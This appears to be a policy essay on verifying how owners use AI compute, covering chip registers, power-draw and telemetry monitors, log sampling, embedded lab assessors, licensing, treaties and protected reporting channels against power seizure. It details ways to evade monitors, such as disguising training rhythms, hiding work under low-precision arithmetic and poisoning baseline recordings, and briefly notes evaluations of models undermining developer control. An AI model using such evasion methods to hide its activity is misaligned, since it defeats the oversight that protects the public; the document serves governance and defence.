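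Keeping the reports secret is risky when the suspects include public officials. If only one agency received the reports, a head of state who controlled that agency could ignore a friendly executive's private use of compute, or use the information to demand some of that compute.

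## Checking an owner's reports, and deciding who receives them

An official who receives a compute report from Google, or from a defence ministry, has little to check it against, because the owner runs the machines, keeps the logs and employs the people who know what the machines did. There are no bills from a cloud provider either, so the official needs evidence from other sources, such as the chips' seller, the electricity supply or an inspector inside the building.

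In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the record such an inspector would want. Each company would log every job in a database, with its chip-hours, type of work, user and model. The scheme is meant to verify that developers have moved compute away from making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could get around basic logs, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's compute, the error for Google DeepMind would be about 95,000 H100-equivalents, six times what the executive in the earlier example diverted. Auditors could therefore miss one person's private project even if they confirmed a broad slowdown in research.

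### Counting chips and electricity

Suppliers' records are the best check on how many chips an owner has. Nvidia knows how many it has sold to Meta, and Google's manufacturing partners know how many TPUs they have made. A government could require suppliers to enter their deliveries in a register, then compare the register with owners' cluster reports. This would reveal if an owner had left out a whole building. The register would grow less accurate as owners resold chips, scrapped them or moved them abroad, so owners would have to report those changes too. The register's errors should still be much smaller than those in Epoch AI's estimates.

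Satellite images can reveal a new data centre, and its electricity use sets a ceiling on the computing inside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much secret work could fit under that ceiling. The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the length of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the owner controls. The meter shows only a total:

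energy = declared operations × energy for each + hidden operations × energy for each + overhead

An owner can run the declared job efficiently, let the inspector assume that it ran inefficiently, and use the leftover chip time for a hidden job. The hidden job has to fit into that time, but it can perform more operations by using lower-precision numbers. Suppose the declared job uses 16-bit numbers and takes half the chips' time. An Nvidia A100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so in the other half it could perform as many hidden 8-bit operations as it could have performed 16-bit operations in the whole period.

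Kimpson and colleagues calculated from measurements on A100s that, in the worst case, a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. One schedule that an owner could actually run hid at least 41 per cent. The worst case fell to 5.9 per cent under the tightest restrictions, which included the inspector's right to rerun the declared work. That is still nearly six times the executive's 1 per cent, and the calculation assumes a perfect meter. Electricity records are therefore good evidence of a cluster's size, but not of how much work its owner has left out of a report.

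### Telling training from inference

Several studies in 2026 addressed the narrower question of whether a hidden job is a training run. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. Their software separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy over about 1,400 test runs. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest disguised jobs, which were of kinds new to the software. A cloud provider could use this method on its customers because it controls the chips, but an owner could falsify the readings. Rahman and Tajdari would therefore require tamper-proof monitoring hardware, which does not yet exist.

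A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's electric current during permitted work, then had software flag anything that looked different. Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The software caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

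The method depends on an honest first recording. If the operator secretly trains a model during it, the monitor will treat training as normal. Adding 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 used to set the alarm level made the monitor miss one disguised run completely. The study also covered only one chip running a small model. If each of 100,000 chips had its own monitor with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

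One meter for a whole building would be easier to install and guard. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for this pattern. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 per cent of cases. The most effective disguise was to vary the amount of work in each cycle. This hid up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but the meter still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, the disguise also made training use 93 per cent more compute.

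These results come from simulated data, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger a false alarm. The simulation also focuses on large runs. Its main job uses 90 per cent of the computing power, and four small training runs of about 1.25 per cent each continue in the background whether or not the operator is hiding anything, so a secret run on 1 per cent of the chips would look like one of them.

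The executive in the earlier example might not train anything and might instead run 600,000 copies of a finished model. That is inference, which all these monitors would treat as permitted work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

### Looking at the jobs themselves

To learn what a job was for, an inspector has to examine the job. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, which rely on the chips, equipment around them or people. Its methods include tapping the network to analyse traffic between machines, and rerunning part of the declared work. A rerun can show that a declared job is real and how much compute it needs. If all the declared jobs need only 90 per cent of the chips' time, the owner has to explain how the other 10 per cent was used.

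An inspector who can read the logs does not have to read all of them. Suppose 1 per cent of a company's chip-hours carry a false label, and the inspector picks chip-hours at random and examines the job behind each one. The chance of finding at least one false label in n picks is:

1 − 0.99^n

With 300 picks, the chance is about 95 per cent. This works only if the log is complete and the inspector can recognise a false label. An executive's plan for taking over a government would be easier to recognise than a subtle change to training data. Even so, random checks could find a diversion too small for any of the power meters to detect, and inspectors need a legal right of access more than new technology to carry them out.

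Chips could eventually help by producing signed records that their owner cannot alter. Designs for hardware that could prove certain work was not done are still at an early stage. Existing cryptographic proofs also have gaps. In their study of power draw, Kimpson and colleagues note that proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, and that a "hollow" model can pass some proofs of inference with little computation. Google designs its own chips, so outsiders would also have to check that the design did not let Google forge the records.

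Whistleblowers can report who ordered a computing job and why, which no meter measures, as long as people rather than AI systems are still doing the work.

These sources of evidence differ in how well they would work against a government that runs its own compute:

| Evidence | What it shows best | When the owner is a government |
|---|---|---|
| Sales register | Number of chips | Works if foreign companies supply the chips and their governments share the records |
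| Satellite images | Location and rough size | Works without consent, but less well for small or underground sites |
| Power meters and network taps | Large hidden training runs | Someone the government does not control must install and guard them |
| Reruns and log checks | Whether jobs match their labels | Inspectors need security clearance or a treaty |
| Signed records from chips | Which jobs ran, once the technology exists | Both sides must trust the chip's design |
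| Whistleblowers | Purpose and people | Works without consent, at great personal risk |

### Assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

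METR had already spent 11 weeks, from August to October, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed data on training compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers about the redactions.

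Estimates of how much AI assistance contributed to Anthropic's speed-up depend heavily on how the company divides its compute. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would also give them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. Outsiders would need detailed figures to settle the question, but Anthropic treats compute information as commercially sensitive.

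Anthropic publishes some figures on how it allocates its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* makes compute allocation one of three measures for the public to follow, and says that embedded evaluators will monitor such figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, in one week of July 2026, about 6 per cent of the company's research and development compute went to safety work and about 12 per cent to research carried out by AI. These are totals for broad categories that Anthropic chose, so they would not reveal a single large user.

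In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the list of what they may see, which includes source code, saved versions of models, training data and monitoring systems, but not how OpenAI divides its compute. Each assessor has a set subject. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months testing whether models try to undermine their developers' control.

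Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in full. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the access "not comparable" to an employee's.

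Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to make the assessments deeper. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges the lack of standards and adds that there is no settled way to pay for the work.

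Companies that own their compute can accept assessors too. Google and Meta gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Like most of the later assessments, that exercise looked for AI systems that might misbehave, so it would not cover an executive who misused an obedient system.

Such an executive might also be able to expel the assessors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges is right about this, and OpenAI's assessors have no such authority over OpenAI either. But expelling assessors would attract attention, so their presence has some value even without legal powers.

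### Separation, licences and limits on partnerships

Lawmakers could instead change who is allowed to own compute. The most drastic option would bar frontier developers from owning large clusters, so Google would have to give up either DeepMind or the data centres DeepMind uses. A 1906 US law similarly barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. Three years later, the Supreme Court ruled that a railway could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. A compute law would therefore need to cover common ownership from the start.

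At $5.60 per chip-hour, DeepMind's compute would cost about $78 billion a year to rent. A customer of that size would pay less, and much of the bill would be a transfer between two companies that used to be one. The main losses would come from years of litigation and from Google no longer being able to plan chips, data centres and models together. Officials would gain a second set of records, and a separate company would be able to cut off DeepMind's compute. They would still not find the executive's 1 per cent, because the new provider would bill it to DeepMind like any other job.

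A licence would interfere less with how companies work. Nobody could run a cluster above a certain size without one, and its conditions could include meters, complete logs and resident inspectors. Heim and colleagues suggested licences for compute providers, and these would also work for owners that have no customers. Anthropic and Accenture, the consulting firm that will evaluate its models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, or about 2 per cent of what Anthropic spends on compute at its rate for the first half of 2026. A few inspectors checking logs would cost far less. The greater danger is that an agency with the power to close a data centre could threaten a company that has displeased the president, so companies would need a quick right of appeal to a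 court.

Limits on partnerships between providers and developers are meant to reduce their incentive to collude. Lawmakers could require every large contract to let the provider suspend service immediately, which would do little harm unless providers abused the power. Capping providers' stakes in developers would do much more harm, because it would cut off billions of dollars of investment in companies such as Anthropic. Google and Meta can fund their laboratories from their own profits, so a cap would give them an advantage over developers that need outside money. It might also push Anthropic to build its own data centres sooner.

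Of these measures, a licence with a right to inspect logs is the most cost-effective way to expose misuse by an owner. Separation would make a developer easier to stop, but officials would still need an insider to tell them when to do so.

### Checks between governments

A government that owns its compute would be licensing itself. Another government could check it instead, if both agreed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors exclude compute too small for a large training run, then verify that the rest is not being used for one. It focuses on training because nobody yet understands the dangers well enough to ban only dangerous AI.

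People often compare checking an owner's reports with nuclear inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency checks it with measurements, seals, cameras and dust samples. Parts of that system would transfer well to compute, because inspectors can count and seal chips, and large data centres are hard to hide.

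Other parts of nuclear inspection would not carry over to compute. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure does not fall each year as the compute needed for a dangerous model does when methods improve. A data centre can switch from permitted inference to forbidden training in seconds, and back again before an inspector arrives. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, whereas a finished computation leaves files that the owner can delete or copy elsewhere. Inspectors would also work close to model weights and military secrets, which both sides would want to protect from spies.

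Nuclear inspection is also weakest in the countries where AI inspection would matter most. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. The United States and China, which lead in AI, are two of the five.

A better model may be the arms-control treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other's missiles. Each side accepted inspectors because it wanted to send its own. Either side can withdraw that consent, as Russia did in 2023 when it suspended its participation in the last of these treaties. A country that buys its chips abroad has another reason to agree to monitoring. The Emirati company G42 accepted American monitoring for that reason. Without consent, a foreign government has to rely on satellites, trade records and informants.

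Even a successful treaty would mainly protect other countries. Inspectors looking for undeclared training runs would have no reason to object if a president used a declared cluster to watch political opponents.

### Who should receive the reports

Compute reports could help a president seize power, although they are supposed to restrain such a president. If every owner reported to a department under the president, the president would learn where the country's largest clusters are, how much each can do, who controls them and which safeguards stand in the way. The president could use this information to choose which executives to pressure or which data centres to claim under emergency powers.

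The objection is weaker for a list of clusters, because a president can already find large data centres from satellite images and electricity records, and can probably demand more information through the Defense Production Act. A president would learn much more from the names of the people who command the most compute and from what they use it for.

Forethought recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. It also wants several independent parties to have access to the most capable AI, so that no small group has sole access. Lawmakers could apply the same principle to compute reports by having owners file them simultaneously with an executive agency, legislators from several parties and an auditor outside the executive. The agency then couldn't suppress or change a report without the others noticing.

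The list of names needs stronger protection. Owners could encrypt it and divide the key among five holders, so that any three together could decrypt the list. The holders might be the agency, one legislator from each main party, the auditor and a judge. A president who controlled the agency would then need the help of two more holders, either to read the list or to stop the others from reading it.

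Sharing secrets with a few legislators has not always allowed them to oversee a programme properly. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government told only a few congressional leaders about its warrantless wiretapping programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice-president in 2003 that he could not properly evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult staff or lawyers. Legislators who receive compute reports would therefore need technical staff with security clearance. Congress closed its own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

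Auditors need protection from dismissal too. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who audit federal departments from within. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. The head of the Government Accountability Office would be a safer recipient, because only Congress can remove that person. State officials are another option, because a president cannot dismiss them. California and New York will both receive summaries of internal AI use from 2027.

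None of this would stop a government that already controlled the legislature and the courts. It could repeal the law or ignore it, and in China there would be no independent recipient. Sharing reports also fails if the president and the owners work together, because every recipient would get the same false report. Inspectors would therefore have to answer to several bodies as well, so that the president could not stop their inspections. Quarterly reports might also be too slow, because someone with a very large AI workforce might need less than three months to act. An owner should therefore have to report a sudden large reallocation of compute within days.

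Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but argues that some are hard for one person to remove and that leaders may never seriously consider a coup without a clear opportunity. That is plausible in a country whose institutions still work, where a president would have to repeal the reporting law in public or persuade several rivals to keep quiet. Either would give opponents some warning. Forethought also argues that leaders have good reason to support such protections while none of them knows who will be able to abuse the technology. That reason weakens once one of them has a clear lead, so lawmakers would need to choose the recipients before then.
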